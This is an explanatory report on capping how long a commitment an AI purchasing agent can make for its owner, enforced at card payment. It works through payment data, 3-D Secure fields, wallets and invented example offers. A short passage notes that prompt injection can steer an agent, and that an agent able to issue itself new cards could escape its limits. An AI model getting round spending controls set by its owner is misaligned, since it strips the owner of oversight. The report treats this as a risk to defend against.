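# Limiting the length of commitments AI agents can buy, at the point of payment

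## How AI agents pay, and why long purchases are hard to undo

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages, filling in forms, calling other software and, where its owner allows it, paying for things. The owner is the person or company whose money the agent spends. Agents buy goods from online shops, and they also buy services that run over time, such as software subscriptions, internet domain names and rented computing capacity. Because these services have a duration as well as a price, an agent can stay within its budget on every purchase and still commit its owner to a service for one year or even ten.

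Payments by AI agents are recent and still few. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive said it was "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Banks differ on whether to allow these payments. *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, reports that customers can let agents use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, while JPMorgan Chase, the largest American card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that hold a customer's card details. The article relies on unnamed sources for the JPMorgan claim.

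### One payment, from checkout to settlement

Suppose a small company tells its agent to set up a newsletter and lets it spend up to 100 dollars at a time. The agent chooses a 99-dollar plan from a mailing service and pays by card. Besides the agent and its owner, the payment involves the merchant (the mailing service), the merchant's processor (the firm that handles its card payments), the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard) and the issuer (the bank or company that provides the card and approves or declines each charge).

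The agent has the most information. It has the owner's instructions and can see the price, plan and terms on the merchant's page, though it may misread any of this. It can refuse by not buying.

What the owner sees depends on the set-up. When Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe, launched its service for agents, owners had to review every purchase. The agent sent a spending request with some context, and the owner approved it on the web or in an app before the agent received anything to pay with. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, also announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without asking. If an owner allows that, a purchase can go through without any human on the buyer's side looking at the checkout.

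The merchant knows what it is selling and for how long because it wrote the terms. It can turn the agent away, as Amazon did in September 2026 when it blocked purchases by Muse, Meta's personal assistant. If it accepts the order, it sends the card details and the amount to its processor. The processor can warn against a payment or stop it, usually because it suspects fraud. If the processor doesn't stop the payment, the request goes over the network to the issuer. The network sets the rules and the message formats. It doesn't issue cards, and Mastercard doesn't contract directly with merchants (Herbst-Murphy, 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*).

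The issuer then checks that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has enough buying power for the amount. The merchant's request and the issuer's reply together make up the authorisation. Some issuing services let cardholders add their own checks to this step. Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, which provides cards for agents to use, sends a request to the account holder's software at every purchase attempt. The software has two seconds by default to approve or decline before the card's standing rules decide. Stripe's sample request includes an amount and the merchant's name, line of business and location, but has no field for the length of a contract.

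Approval places a hold on the cardholder's funds, according to the processor Worldpay, and the merchant then gathers its approved payments and submits them. Next, the banks on the two sides exchange the details of each transaction, which is called clearing. Money passes between the banks only at the final step, settlement. At Stripe, the whole process usually takes one or two days from authorisation.

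The gap gives the owner little room to stop a payment. Under the Mastercard rules that Herbst-Murphy describes, the issuer must honour an authorised payment that the merchant's side submits on time, and must also honour a late one if the account is still open and in good standing. The paper is more than a decade old, and rules differ between networks, but the order of events has not changed. The issuer's last chance to refuse a payment outright is when it replies to the authorisation request, and after that the owner has to ask for the money back.

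### Virtual cards, agent tokens and mandates

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card. The issuer can give it its own limits and close it without affecting the owner's other cards. Merchants handle it like any other card number, so an agent can type it into an ordinary checkout page. Link uses virtual cards that work only once, for the exact purchase amount. Stripe charges the owner's real card just afterwards, as Mint describes.

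An agent token stands in for a card or account and hides the real card number. It is given to an agent or a seller with limits on amount, seller or time. Stripe's *Build your checkout flow for agentic commerce* describes a flow in which the agent requests a token for one seller and one amount and sends it to that seller, who uses it to create the payment. Visa and Mastercard have their own tokens. Fourez and Haymond (2025) write in *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments* that with Mastercard's tokens, the user's limits apply every time the agent acts, including for recurring payments.

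One-time virtual card numbers and tokens compete to some extent. The Paypers reports that Mastercard does not support the one-time numbers as a solution and regards them as an interim step that processors have chosen before full use of tokens. For now, an agent's owner may well encounter both.

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an open specification for agent purchases, uses two kinds. The merchant verifies the checkout mandate, and the payment mandate goes to the payment credential provider, the merchant's processor and the payment network, if one is involved. The owner can approve one finished purchase, or sign constraints in advance and let the agent find a purchase that fits them.

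### Three periods that are easy to confuse

All of these instruments can carry a time limit, which restricts how long someone can use the credential to pay. An owner who sees "expires in one hour" on an agent's token may think it also limits the length of what the agent can commit to, but it doesn't. AP2 recommends that a mandate for an absent owner expire as soon as the agent's task allows. That is good practice against theft and misuse, but a mandate that expires in ten minutes can still authorise a ten-year domain registration.

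The billing interval is the time between charges. People often take it for the length of the contract because it appears on the card statement. The minimum term is how long the contract binds the buyer, whatever the payment schedule. A twelve-month contract paid in monthly instalments has a billing interval of one month and a minimum term of one year.

A few invented purchases show how freely the periods vary:

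| Purchase | How long the credential works | Billing interval | How long the purchase binds the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual plan, paid in advance with a single-use card | One charge | A year | A year |
| Annual plan, paid monthly with a card that stays open | Until the owner closes the card | A month | A year |
| Rolling monthly plan, paid with a card that stays open | Until the owner closes the card | A month | A month |
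| Ten-year domain registration, paid with a one-hour token | An hour | None: a single payment | Ten years, all prepaid |

If the two monthly-billed plans in the middle of the table both cost 99 dollars a month, their first charges are identical, and a limit of 100 dollars per purchase allows both. But one plan commits the company to 99 dollars and the other to 1,188, of which 1,089 is not yet due when the issuer approves the first payment. A monthly spending limit of 100 dollars would also allow both, because no single month's charge exceeds it.

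The last column shows commitment length, the time from purchase until the buyer has no unavoidable payments or non-refundable prepaid service left. This is the column that matters to an owner who wants to be able to change course.

### Why an owner would limit the commitment

The case for a limit is that an owner who discovers an unwanted long purchase may be unable to reverse it. Suppose the company wanted the newsletter for one event, but notices a week later that its agent has paid for a year of the mailing service in advance. The company can freeze the card or revoke the agent's token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, a seller cannot create a payment with a revoked token. Both measures stop new spending, but neither recovers the $99 the merchant already has. Any refund depends on the merchant's terms. Even a willing merchant may find the refund awkward,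 since some merchant executives told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint carried, that temporary cards make returns harder to process.

A formal dispute through the card system is also a poor fit. The typical case in Stripe's guidance is an overcharge, where the issuer authorised 75 dollars and the merchant settled 92. In the newsletter case, the merchant charged the advertised price for the plan the agent selected, and the authorised and settled amounts match. The complaint is that the agent chose badly, and banks are making clear that they consider this the customer's problem. Mint reports that some plan to tell customers that letting an agent shop with a card is equivalent to lending the card to a relative or friend.

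Two large banks have put the same idea into their online banking terms. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, a JPMorgan Chase agreement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 provides that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's terms, effective from 24 November 2026, likewise treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer. These clauses concern agents that act inside bank accounts and do not govern a contract with a mailing service. Still, they give an owner little reason to hope that the bank will cover a bad purchase, so it makes sense to set the limit beforehand.

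Switching off the agent can make things worse. An agent that has rented servers may be the only thing keeping track of them. If the owner stops it, the servers keep running and the supplier keeps charging for them. Instalments under an annual contract also remain due after the card stops working, so the owner can still owe money when a charge is declined.

Long commitments can be worthwhile. Annual plans often cost less per month than monthly ones, and a company that is sure of its domain name may sensibly register it for ten years. But an owner may not want an agent working on an afternoon's task to make that choice without being asked, just because it is allowed to spend 100 dollars.

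### Why put the limit at the point of payment

Telling the agent not to buy anything longer than a month is the simplest measure, but it can fail. The agent may overlook the instruction, or mistake an annual contract for a monthly one because the page advertises a monthly price. Someone may also plant text on a web page to steer the agent, an attack called prompt injection, which the National Law Review lists among the risks that worry banks. A rule applied by the issuer does not depend on how the agent reads its instructions or the page. AP2 similarly requires any party that checks a mandate to do so in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that gives the same result for the same input, even if that party uses a language model for other work.

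Payment is also a step common to purchases from very different merchants. A setting in the owner's account with one cloud supplier has no effect at another supplier, but a rule on the card applies wherever the agent uses that card. The timing is useful too, because the check happens after the agent has decided what to buy and before the issuer has promised the money.

To keep the rule out of the agent's reach, the owner must keep the power to create credentials and change their limits, or give it to software that the agent cannot alter. With Stripe's shared payment tokens, "the agent", meaning the application that holds the Stripe account, sets the maximum amount and the expiry. Stripe also lets an agent create new virtual cards if the account's permissions allow it, and an agent that can issue itself a new card can largely avoid the limits on the old one.

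The payer's side seldom sees the contract. If a year of a basic plan and a month of a premium plan both cost 99 dollars, the issuer receives the same request for either. Visa's *Protecting legal commerce* (2022) states that the company has no visibility into the items a consumer buys. The code for the merchant's line of business doesn't show them either. Zmuda writes in *Seeing like a network*, an article from the card-issuing platform Increase, that such codes "classify the entity, not the basket". Newer agent tokens can carry a note of what the consumer wanted, according to Mint, but the note doesn't give the merchant's terms. Under AP2, the merchant receives the detailed record of the purchase, and the payment mandate refers to it through a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the record without disclosing its contents. An issuer asked to decline anything longer than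 a month therefore has to learn the term from a merchant that declares it, or from a list of merchants and plans whose terms the owner has already checked.

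## Defining the limit: what counts as commitment length

Software cannot apply a limit of "nothing longer than a month" until the owner has settled which period the month refers to. The seller's wording is little help. MacRumors' *Apple Introduces App Store Monthly Subscriptions With 12-Month Commitment* (2026) reports that Apple introduced such subscriptions in April 2026. According to heise online's article *App Store*, the option excludes the United States and Singapore. Subscribers can cancel at any time, but they must still make all the agreed payments, and cancelling only prevents a renewal after that. An agent that looks for "monthly" and "cancel at any time" would find both phrases in a description of this plan and commit its owner for a year.

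### The formula

Suppose the owner changes their mind right after the purchase and gives notice at once. Some payments may still fall due, and the owner may already have paid for service that the merchant will not refund. Commitment length runs from the purchase to the later of the two dates on which these end:

**commitment length = the later of (last unavoidable payment, end of non-refundable prepaid service) − date of purchase**

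Both dates are necessary because either one can come later. On a twelve-month plan paid monthly in advance, the last payment falls eleven months after the purchase and the service ends a month later. When a service bills afterwards, the last payment comes after the service ends. The cloud company DigitalOcean collects most charges on the first day of the following month, according to its *How to Pay Your Bill*. A customer who rents a server there on 1 March and deletes it the same day can still have a small payment due on 1 April, 31 days later.

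Commitment length runs from the date of purchase, even if the service starts later. If an agent buys a month of service that begins in three months, the commitment length is about four months. A limit of 31 days is safer than "one month" because it covers every calendar month and is unambiguous.

Notice periods can lengthen a plan that looks monthly. For example, a plan might require 30 days' notice and end only at the close of a billing month. If the agent signs up on 1 March and the owner gives notice that day, the plan ends on 31 March. If the agent signs up on 1 February in a non-leap year and the owner gives notice that day, the notice runs into March, a second payment falls due, and the plan lasts 59 days. Whether the plan meets a 31-day limit therefore depends on when it starts, so the checker (the software that applies the limit) has to work out the dates for each purchase.

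Accountants have a similar problem when they decide how much of a contract a supplier may count as revenue. Under the American revenue standard, as the accounting firm PwC explains, a contract that the customer can end early without paying compensation may in substance be a shorter contract with a right to renew. Deloitte's *Technology Highlights* gives the example of a one-year software licence for $1,200 that the customer may end at the close of any month, so calling the licence "annual" does not settle its length. For an agent's owner, though, a right to leave is worth little without a refund, so if the owner has paid the $1,200 in advance and cannot get the unused part back, the commitment length is a year.

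The accounting treatment of notice also fits the formula. Lighthouse Law's *Quick Tip #20*, a law firm's note, explains that a supplier with no right to exit charges can recognise revenue only for the notice period. A three-year contract with three months' notice and no exit charges therefore counts as three months, which is still too long for an owner with a 31-day limit.

### When nobody gives notice

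The formula gives the shortest length an attentive owner can achieve. The "length if nobody acts" uses the same two dates but assumes that no one ever cancels, so trials turn into paid plans, notice deadlines pass and plans renew. If a plan renews until someone cancels it, there is no last payment, and this length is infinite.

This second figure matters most when the owner has stopped the agent, because the plans the agent bought keep renewing. Adobe, for example, renews its monthly plans for individuals in the United States without notice until the customer cancels. By contrast, registrars (the companies that sell domain names) must send one reminder about a month before a name expires and another about a week before, according to *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. But if the agent registered the name with a mailbox that only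 the agent reads, the reminders won't reach the owner.

A checker does not have to guess which of the two cases will happen. It can calculate both and apply the limit to each.

### Six invented offers

The following offers are invented. Unless the table states otherwise, offers A, B and C renew for the same period until someone cancels, the domain in D does not renew, and the merchant gives no refunds.

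| Invented offer | Commitment length | Length if nobody acts | 31-day limit on commitment length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a $20 monthly plan, cancellable at any time | One month | No end, one month at a time | Passes |
| B: the same plan, prepaid for a year at $192 | One year | No end, one year at a time | Fails |
| C: a one-year minimum term at $16 a month, with an exit fee of half the remaining payments | One month, if the owner pays $88 to leave | No end, one year at a time | Passes |
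| D: a ten-year domain registration for $120 | Ten years | Ten years | Fails |
| E: a free 14-day trial that turns into B | None | No end: 14 days, then one year at a time | Passes |
| F: $200 of usage credit that never expires | No end date | No end date | Cannot be calculated |

The results for A and B are what the owner would expect. But C and E pass even though each can cost the owner a year's payments, and F has no date to compare with the limit, so the rule needs more than a limit on commitment length.

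### Leaving early at a price

C costs $192 over the year, the same as B. After the first payment of $16, eleven payments totaling $176 remain, and the owner can leave by paying half of that, $88. An owner who leaves then has paid $104 for one month of service. Each further month costs $16 but reduces the exit fee by $8, so the total rises by $8 a month until it reaches $192.

Adobe sells a yearly contract with monthly payments in the United States. A customer who cancels after the first 14 days pays 50% of what they still owe under the contract. In Adobe's example, a customer who cancels in the ninth month pays half the fee for the remaining three months.

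In California, customers with individual plans instead pay 30% of the annual commitment, which would be a fixed $57.60 at offer C's prices. This fee would be lower than half the remaining payments during the first four months and higher from the fifth. From the ninth month, leaving would cost more than staying, because only $48 or less would remain to be paid. A checker therefore needs to know how the fee is calculated and the date on which it applies, because a percentage alone could refer to either the annual commitment or the remaining payments.

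The owner needs a limit on exit cost as well as a limit on time. If leaving costs more than the exit-cost limit, the checker should count the whole minimum term. Similarly, in accounting, a contract with a substantive penalty for early termination is likely to have a term equal to its stated term, according to PwC. Accountants can use judgement about what is substantive, and the standard-setter's staff, in guidance carried by PwC, decline to set a fixed threshold, but software needs a number. An owner might choose $20, the price of one month of offer A, in which case C counts as a one-year contract and fails. The same limit would also catch a month-to-month plan that charges $100 to close the account, which a time limit alone would miss.

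The exit cost could include only the fee or also the other costs of leaving. Moving a newsletter to another service, for example, may mean exporting the subscriber list and rebuilding the templates, which can cost more than any fee in the contract. Accounting rules differ on whether to count such costs. The international standard for leases treats a lease as enforceable until both sides can leave with "no more than an insignificant penalty". PwC's *IFRS IC decision on IFRS 16 lease term* reports that the standard's interpretations committee decided to count the broader economics of the contract, as well as the contractual payments, as part of that penalty. For American revenue accounting, Deloitte explains that economic compulsion does not count when a customer can leave without penalty.

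The narrower reading is the practical one for a check at payment, because software can calculate a fee from the terms but can't reliably price the work of moving. The owner should know that an offer can pass the check and still be troublesome to leave.

Relying on a merchant's leniency is no safer. PwC discusses a 24-month contract whose supplier has let past customers leave after 12 months without collecting the penalty. The contract lasts 12 months if the law treats that practice as restricting the supplier's rights and 24 if it does not, which may vary by jurisdiction. A checker cannot settle this during a purchase, so it should use the written terms. Statutory cancellation rights can also shorten a contract, but they depend on the buyer and the place.

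### Trials, refund windows and renewals

During the trial in E, the owner can leave without paying, so the commitment length is zero. On day 14, the merchant charges $192 for a year of service, which the owner cannot return. A limit on the commitment that results if nobody acts would stop this purchase at signup, before any payment is due.

A refund window has much the same effect as a trial. Adobe gives a full refund to a customer who cancels a prepaid annual plan within 14 days of the initial order, but nothing after that. If B had such a window, an owner who gave notice immediately would get everything back, and the commitment length would be zero. But if nobody noticed the purchase within 14 days, the owner would have paid for the year. The window is useful to an owner who reviews purchases every week, but a one-year plan bought by an agent that works unattended should still count as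 a one-year plan. The window also may not reopen when the plan renews, and Adobe lists no refund after renewal.

A strict 31-day limit on how long a plan lasts if nobody acts also rejects A, because A renews forever. The simplest fix is to require that renewal be off from the start. The agent or owner then has to decide each month whether to buy another month. This is inconvenient for a service the owner wants to keep, so they might make an exception for plans that renew for 31 days or less at a time. Such a plan can still waste money for years if everyone forgets it, but whoever discovers it can leave within about a month. E does not qualify because its first paid period lasts a year.

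Applying the exception requires knowing what a plan renews into. Adobe's yearly contract with monthly payments becomes an ordinary monthly plan in the United States after the first year, while its prepaid annual plan renews for another year. According to Android Developers' *ProductDetails.InstallmentPlanDetails*, an app on Google's Android store can read how many payments a subscriber commits to at signup and, separately, how many after a renewal. The second number is zero if the plan becomes an ordinary monthly one on renewal.

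Apple separates the next monthly charge from the renewal of the commitment. When a customer cancels halfway through a 12-month commitment, the commitment setting changes to "will not renew", but the monthly billing setting stays on until the twelve months are over, according to Apple's *Managing the life cycle of monthly subscriptions with a 12-month commitment*. A checker that read only the commitment setting might miss the remaining payments.

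### Credit that never expires

Some services that agents themselves use have offers much like Offer F. According to DigitalOcean's *Billing Release Notes*, since 1 October 2026 customers have been able to keep a prepaid balance for running AI models and agents on the company's computers. They can add between $5 and $500 at a time, and $200 is one of the preset amounts. The balance does not expire, and DigitalOcean does not refund it.

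Time limits do not work well here. A checker that treats the missing end date as infinity refuses even a $5 top-up that the agent would use within the hour, while one that ignores the missing date allows any amount. An expiry date does not help much. OpenAI's credits generally expire after a year under its *Service credit terms*, and Anthropic's *Credit Terms* set the same period for purchased credits. Neither company normally refunds them. The formula gives these credits a length of one year, shorter than F's, yet the owner is worse off because any unused money is lost after the year.

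Refundability matters more than expiry. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek also sells a balance that never expires, but DeepSeek's *FAQ* states that customers can have the unused part refunded through the billing page. Money that the owner can take back at any time is not a commitment, however long it may stay in the account. (Deleting the account forfeits the balance, so the owner should request the refund first.)

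For non-refundable credit, the owner can limit stored value, the unspent money one supplier holds, instead of time. A sensible limit is what the agent would normally use in 31 days, say $50. The limit must apply to the existing balance plus the new purchase. Otherwise the agent could buy $50 of credit four times and end up with the equivalent of offer F.

Credit can also renew. Automatic reloading is on by default on DigitalOcean's page for adding funds, and *How to Manage Serverless Inference Prepayment* advises customers to switch it off if they want a one-time payment. If the agent leaves it on, DigitalOcean charges the card again whenever the balance falls to a set threshold. Even after the agent stops, any other program that draws on the balance can still trigger a charge. The check on credit should therefore require that automatic reloading be off.

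### Domains and resale

D far exceeds the limit, but so would any ordinary domain registration. According to ICANN's *FAQs*, registrars sell names under generic endings such as .com in one-year steps, up to a maximum of ten years remaining. An owner who wants the agent to register names needs a separate limit for them, such as 366 days, which would allow a one-year registration and still exclude D. At D's price of $12 a year, the owner would then risk $12 at a time instead of $120.

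When a checker measures the length of a commitment, it should ignore possible resale and count less than the full term only if the merchant has promised to refund the unused part or take the purchase back. ICANN refers customers who want to delete a ten-year domain registration early to their registrar, whose terms determine any refund, and warns that someone else may then be able to register the name immediately. Customers can move a name to another registrar from 60 days after the initial registration, but the move does not in itself return the money. They might also sell the name, if someone offers an acceptable price. OpenAI customers don't have even that option, because the company prohibits them from selling or transferring their credits.

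### The complete rule and the facts it needs

With the example limits used here, an agent may make an ordinary purchase if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The commitment length is 31 days or less.
2. Leaving immediately costs no more than $20 beyond what the owner has already paid.
3. The length if nobody acts is 31 days or less, unless the owner allows renewals and every period, including the first paid one, lasts 31 days or less.

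For non-refundable usage credit, a $50 limit on the unspent balance and a ban on automatic reloading replace the two limits on time. Offer A passes if renewal is off or the owner allows monthly renewals, and the other five offers fail. The dollar amounts are a matter of choice, and a large company might set them much higher.

To apply the rule, a checker needs eight facts about the offer besides its price, whether or not the issuer receives them. The existing credit balance has to come from the owner's account with the supplier. If a fact is missing, the checker should refuse the purchase or ask the owner, because assuming "no minimum term" or "refundable" would let through the purchases the limit is meant to block. The last column of the table gives these facts for offer E.

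| Fact | What the checker needs to know | Offer E |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When the service begins, and when any paid period begins | Trial today, paid plan after 14 days |
| Service end | The last day the payment covers, or the day credit expires | Day 14, then a year after the paid plan begins |
| Minimum term | The period or number of payments that binds the buyer, at signup and after renewal | None during the trial, then one year |
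| Billing interval | The time between charges, and whether they fall before or after the service | One year, in advance |
| Renewal | Whether the plan renews, converts or reloads without a new decision, and for what period and price | Turns into a $192 annual plan, then renews yearly |
| Notice | How much notice the buyer must give, and when it takes effect | Any time before the trial ends, then before each renewal |
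| Exit fee | The amount, or the method of calculating it on a given date | None |
| Refundability | How much the buyer can get back, until when, and whether in money or credit | Nothing once the merchant has charged the $192 |

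## What payment data shows about a contract's term

A card issuer usually has to approve or decline a charge without knowing any of these eight facts. It learns the price and the merchant, and sometimes that more charges may follow. Other parts of the payment system carry dates and intervals, but these describe when the merchant will charge the card, and a contract can bind the buyer for a longer or shorter time than the billing schedule covers.

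### What the authorisation request contains

Stripe's *The Authorization object* describes the record Stripe creates when someone tries to pay with a card it issued. The example record, for a $3.82 purchase, gives the amount and currency, the merchant's name and location, the card network's identifier for the merchant, and the merchant category code 5734, for computer software stores. It also shows whether details such as the security code matched. Apart from information about fuel and company vehicles, the record can break down the amount only into cash-machine fees and cashback, according to *Stripe.Issuing.Authorization*, the documentation for stripity_stripe, an independent software library for Stripe.

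Because the category code describes the merchant, not the product, a software shop has the same code whether it sells a licence for one month or for three years. Stripe's list has a category for direct-marketing merchants that sell subscriptions, and a charge in that category will probably recur. But the code doesn't show how long the subscription lasts, and many companies that sell subscriptions have other codes, such as the one for software stores. An owner can use codes to block whole lines of business, but not to tell a short contract from a long one.

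The merchant's identifier is more precise than its category, although Stripe warns that different card networks may give the same merchant different identifiers. Stripe's *Enriched merchant data* describes other details issuers can look up, such as the merchant's legal name, industry and website. These help an owner recognise who is charging the card, but they don't show what the agent bought.

Suppose the mailing service that sells offer B, the $192 annual plan, also designs newsletter templates for a single payment of $192. The two payment requests can reach the issuer with the same amount, currency, merchant name, merchant identifier and category code. A rule that uses only these fields can't distinguish the two purchases, so if the owner's card allows the template, it also allows the annual plan.

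### Markers for stored cards and repeat charges

Merchants mark some payments in ways that can occasionally distinguish the two purchases. Visa's *Credentialed Transactions Developer Guide* requires merchants to tell the issuer during an authorisation when they store a customer's card details, and to identify every transaction that uses those details. Many of these transactions are merchant-initiated, meaning that the merchant makes them later without the buyer taking part.

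Cybersource, a payment platform that Visa owns, lists several kinds of payment under such standing arrangements: instalments, recurring payments, unscheduled payments and, for Mastercard only, subscriptions and standing orders. The Visa guide describes Mastercard's standing orders as charges at regular, agreed intervals, such as those for electricity, loan repayments and charitable donations. The same marker can appear on a payment from a borrower who has ten years of loan payments left and on one from a donor who may be free to stop tomorrow.

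Offer B renews, so the mailing service has to store the card and should mark the payment as recurring. The template doesn't renew, but its buyer may let the merchant save the card for future purchases. A merchant that sells a one-year plan without renewal doesn't need to store the card. The recurring marker would be the same for a plan that costs $192 a month. At best, an issuer can tell from these markers that more charges may come.

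The owner's own software may not receive even this warning. Neither Stripe's reference nor the library's documentation lists a recurring or stored-card marker as an authorisation field. An owner who wants to use these markers would need to ask the card provider whether it passes them on before the software decides whether to approve a payment.

### Itemised data arrives late

Transactions on some business cards can carry itemised purchase data, which companies use for bookkeeping and expense checks. The stripity_stripe documentation includes receipt lines with a description, quantity and unit cost. For hotels, the merchant can give the check-in date and number of nights, and for flights, whether the ticket is refundable. So card data can already hold a duration and a refund condition, but only for travel. For software, the closest field is the free-text description on a receipt line, where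 a merchant might write "Pro plan, annual" or just "Pro plan".

These details are optional, and merchants normally send them with the clearing record, after the issuer has approved the charge. The library's authorisation object has no field for receipt lines, hotel stays or flights. It has one for fuel, but according to the library, this information typically arrives after approval, once the buyer has filled up.

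Data that arrives a day or two after a purchase cannot stop it, but can still help the owner undo it. If a receipt line contains the word "annual", the owner's software can send an alert while a 14-day refund window like Adobe's is still open. This requires the merchant to send the line and describe the plan clearly, so it can only supplement a limit at payment.

### Recurring fields in 3-D Secure

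The card data that comes closest to showing a contract's term is in 3-D Secure, a protocol that lets an issuer check that the person paying online is the cardholder. Before requesting authorisation, the merchant's side sends details of the purchase to the issuer's authentication software. The software either accepts them without involving the cardholder or issues a challenge, such as a request for approval in a banking app.

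For payments that will repeat, the merchant's side can add several fields, which EMVCo, the body that maintains the standard, defines as follows:

- **Recurring frequency** is the minimum number of days between authorisations.
- **Recurring expiry** is the date after which the merchant will make no further authorisations.
- **Instalment payment data** is the maximum number of authorisations for an instalment purchase.
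- **Recurring amount** and **recurring date** give a fixed later charge and the date it takes effect. They require version 2.3.1 of the protocol, or version 2.2 with an extension.

In one of EMVCo's examples, a cardholder agrees to pay €7.99 a month from 15 September 2023 to 15 October 2024. An issuer with all the fields can calculate that the cardholder will make up to 14 payments, or €111.86 in total. EMVCo describes this cardholder as "committing to pay" until the end date. But the merchant would fill in the same values for a subscriber who may cancel after the first month, because the expiry date only marks when charging ends and no field shows whether the subscriber can cancel sooner.

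Merchants often leave out the expiry date. EMVCo recommends doing so when a subscription has no end date, as is normal for a plan that renews. An empty field can therefore mean either that the plan is open-ended or that the merchant did not supply the date. The payment frequency is more dependable. /n software's *RecurringFrequency Property* (2022), help text from a company that sells 3-D Secure software, lists it as required for recurring and instalment payments. For instalments, CardinalCommerce's *Recurring/Installment Conditional Lookup Fields* also lists the maximum number of payments as required.

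Field labels can also be misleading. CardinalCommerce's *RiskRequest.TransactionInfo.RecurringInfo (Object)*, which describes data for assessing risk, lists both frequency and expiry as optional and defines the expiry as the expiration date of the card on file. A checker that used this date as the end of a subscription would get a result unrelated to the contract.

The invented offers from the previous section show how much these fields could help if every merchant filled them in correctly and the checker could read them. The last column shows the result of refusing any payment with a recurring frequency of more than 31 days.

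| Offer | Charge today | Recurring amount | Recurring frequency | Recurring expiry | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monthly plan | $20 | $20 | 28 days | Empty | Allowed |
| B: prepaid annual plan | $192 | $192 | 365 days | Empty | Refused |
| C: one-year minimum term, paid monthly | $16 | $16 | 28 days | Empty | Allowed |
| D: ten-year domain registration | $120 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Allowed |
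| E: free trial that turns into B | $0 | $192 | 365 days | Empty | Refused |
| F: non-expiring usage credit | $200 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Allowed |

Frequency is more useful than expiry here because the rule catches B and E. When a customer pays in advance, the time until the next charge is usually the length of service they just bought. EMVCo recommends that merchants enter 28 for a monthly plan and 365 for an annual one, and that issuers translate these into "every month" and "annually". EMVCo's own worked examples use 30 for monthly payments, so a checker should accept both 28 and 30 as a month.

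The rule lets C through because its charges are monthly, even though its contract is yearly. The instalment field might have shown the twelve payments, but EMVCo defines instalments as payments for goods or services the merchant has already fully delivered. A mailing service that delivers month by month would normally describe its charges as recurring and leave the instalment field empty. D and F are single payments, so they have no recurring fields to check.

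Merchants also can't show separate amounts for a subscription and a one-off purchase in the same payment. In an EMVCo example, a cardholder spends €42.89 on a one-off purchase and €3.99 on the discounted first month of a subscription, and the merchant sends only the total, €46.88, as today's amount. Some services also charge when an event occurs instead of on a set date. For example, a transit operator might reload a travel card with €30 whenever the balance falls below €15. The merchant can mark the frequency as variable, but the issuer never receives the terms that contain the details.

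The agent's owner may see none of this information. The issuer's authentication software uses the fields to decide whether to challenge the cardholder and what to display if it does. If it accepts the payment without a challenge, no one on the buyer's side sees the frequency. The authorisation record in stripity_stripe's documentation contains only the outcome of 3-D Secure, such as "authenticated" or "failed", so software that applies the owner's rules at that point has no access to what the merchant declared. Many card payments, particularly in the United States, go through without 3-D Secure, and in those cases the merchant doesn't send these fields to anyone.

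### Apple Pay and Google Pay

Apple Pay and Google Pay show the buyer a summary, called a payment sheet, before the buyer approves a purchase. The merchant supplies its contents, and both wallets have fields for repeat charges.

Apple lets the merchant give a start date, an end date and an interval, such as every six months. Its sample is a $20 subscription charged every six months from 1 January 2022 to 1 January 2024. Apple defines the end date as the date of the final payment, so there would be five payments. If each one pays for the following six months, the service runs until the end of June 2024, and an owner who took the end date for the end of the commitment would be wrong by half a year. The commitment might also end much sooner if the buyer can cancel along the way.

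According to Apple, a merchant that requests a recurring payment through Apple Pay must provide a description, the regular billing details and a link where the buyer can manage the payment method. The merchant may also add billing agreement text, which the buyer sees before approving the payment. This text could state the minimum term, but it is optional, and software would have to interpret the merchant's wording to find the term.

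The start and end dates can be missing too. Debian's *ApplePayLineItem.idl*, a file from WebKit, the browser engine in Apple's Safari, gives them no default value, but it sets the interval to one month if the merchant does not specify another. This default probably explains why the payment sheet can label an annual plan as monthly, a fault covered in *Why Is Apple Pay Displaying the Wrong Billing Cycle*, a support article from the subscription-billing company Recurly. The article advises merchants to state the interval explicitly and gives the example of an $84 yearly charge. The error affects only the display, and Recurly still bills once a year, so a buyer who trusted the sheet would expect to commit for a month but would pay for a year.

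Google added comparable fields in April 2026. *New enhancements for merchant initiated transactions with the Google Pay API* (Mengelt, Tu and Patel, 2026) lists fields for introductory periods, billing frequency, fixed or variable amounts, and how long the charges will recur. Merchants can also give a total price for the series if that total is fixed. The sample is a $9.99 monthly subscription with no end.

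Under Google's *Merchant Initiated Transactions (MITs)*, the merchant chooses the payment type and its details, but each request can include only one type. If a service charges a monthly fee and also reloads a prepaid balance, the merchant cannot declare both in the same request. Merchants may also be able to ignore the new types, because PPC Land's *Google Pay API adds recurring deferred and auto reload transaction types* (2026) reports that the older request format still works.

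With either wallet, these details are mainly for the buyer to read on the payment sheet. After the buyer approves, Google sends the merchant the card type, the last digits of the card number and a payment token, and Google's *JSON response objects* lists no billing schedule in that reply. Stripe's authorisation record can show that the buyer used Apple Pay or Google Pay, but it has no field for the schedule either. An agent that types a virtual card number into an ordinary checkout page doesn't open a payment sheet, so the fields don't help its owner.

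### A bank payment with an end date

In the United Kingdom, the payer's bank can hold an end date for variable recurring payments. A regulated payment provider takes these payments directly from a bank account under a standing permission that the account holder has confirmed with the bank. Under the UK's open banking standard, the permission sets a maximum for each payment and a maximum for a period such as a month, and it can also have an end date. The bank refuses payments outside these limits.

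This is stronger than the recurring fields for cards, because the account holder agrees to the limits and their own bank applies them. If a company allows payments of up to £20 a month and ends the permission after three months, the provider can collect at most £60, whatever the merchant's terms are.

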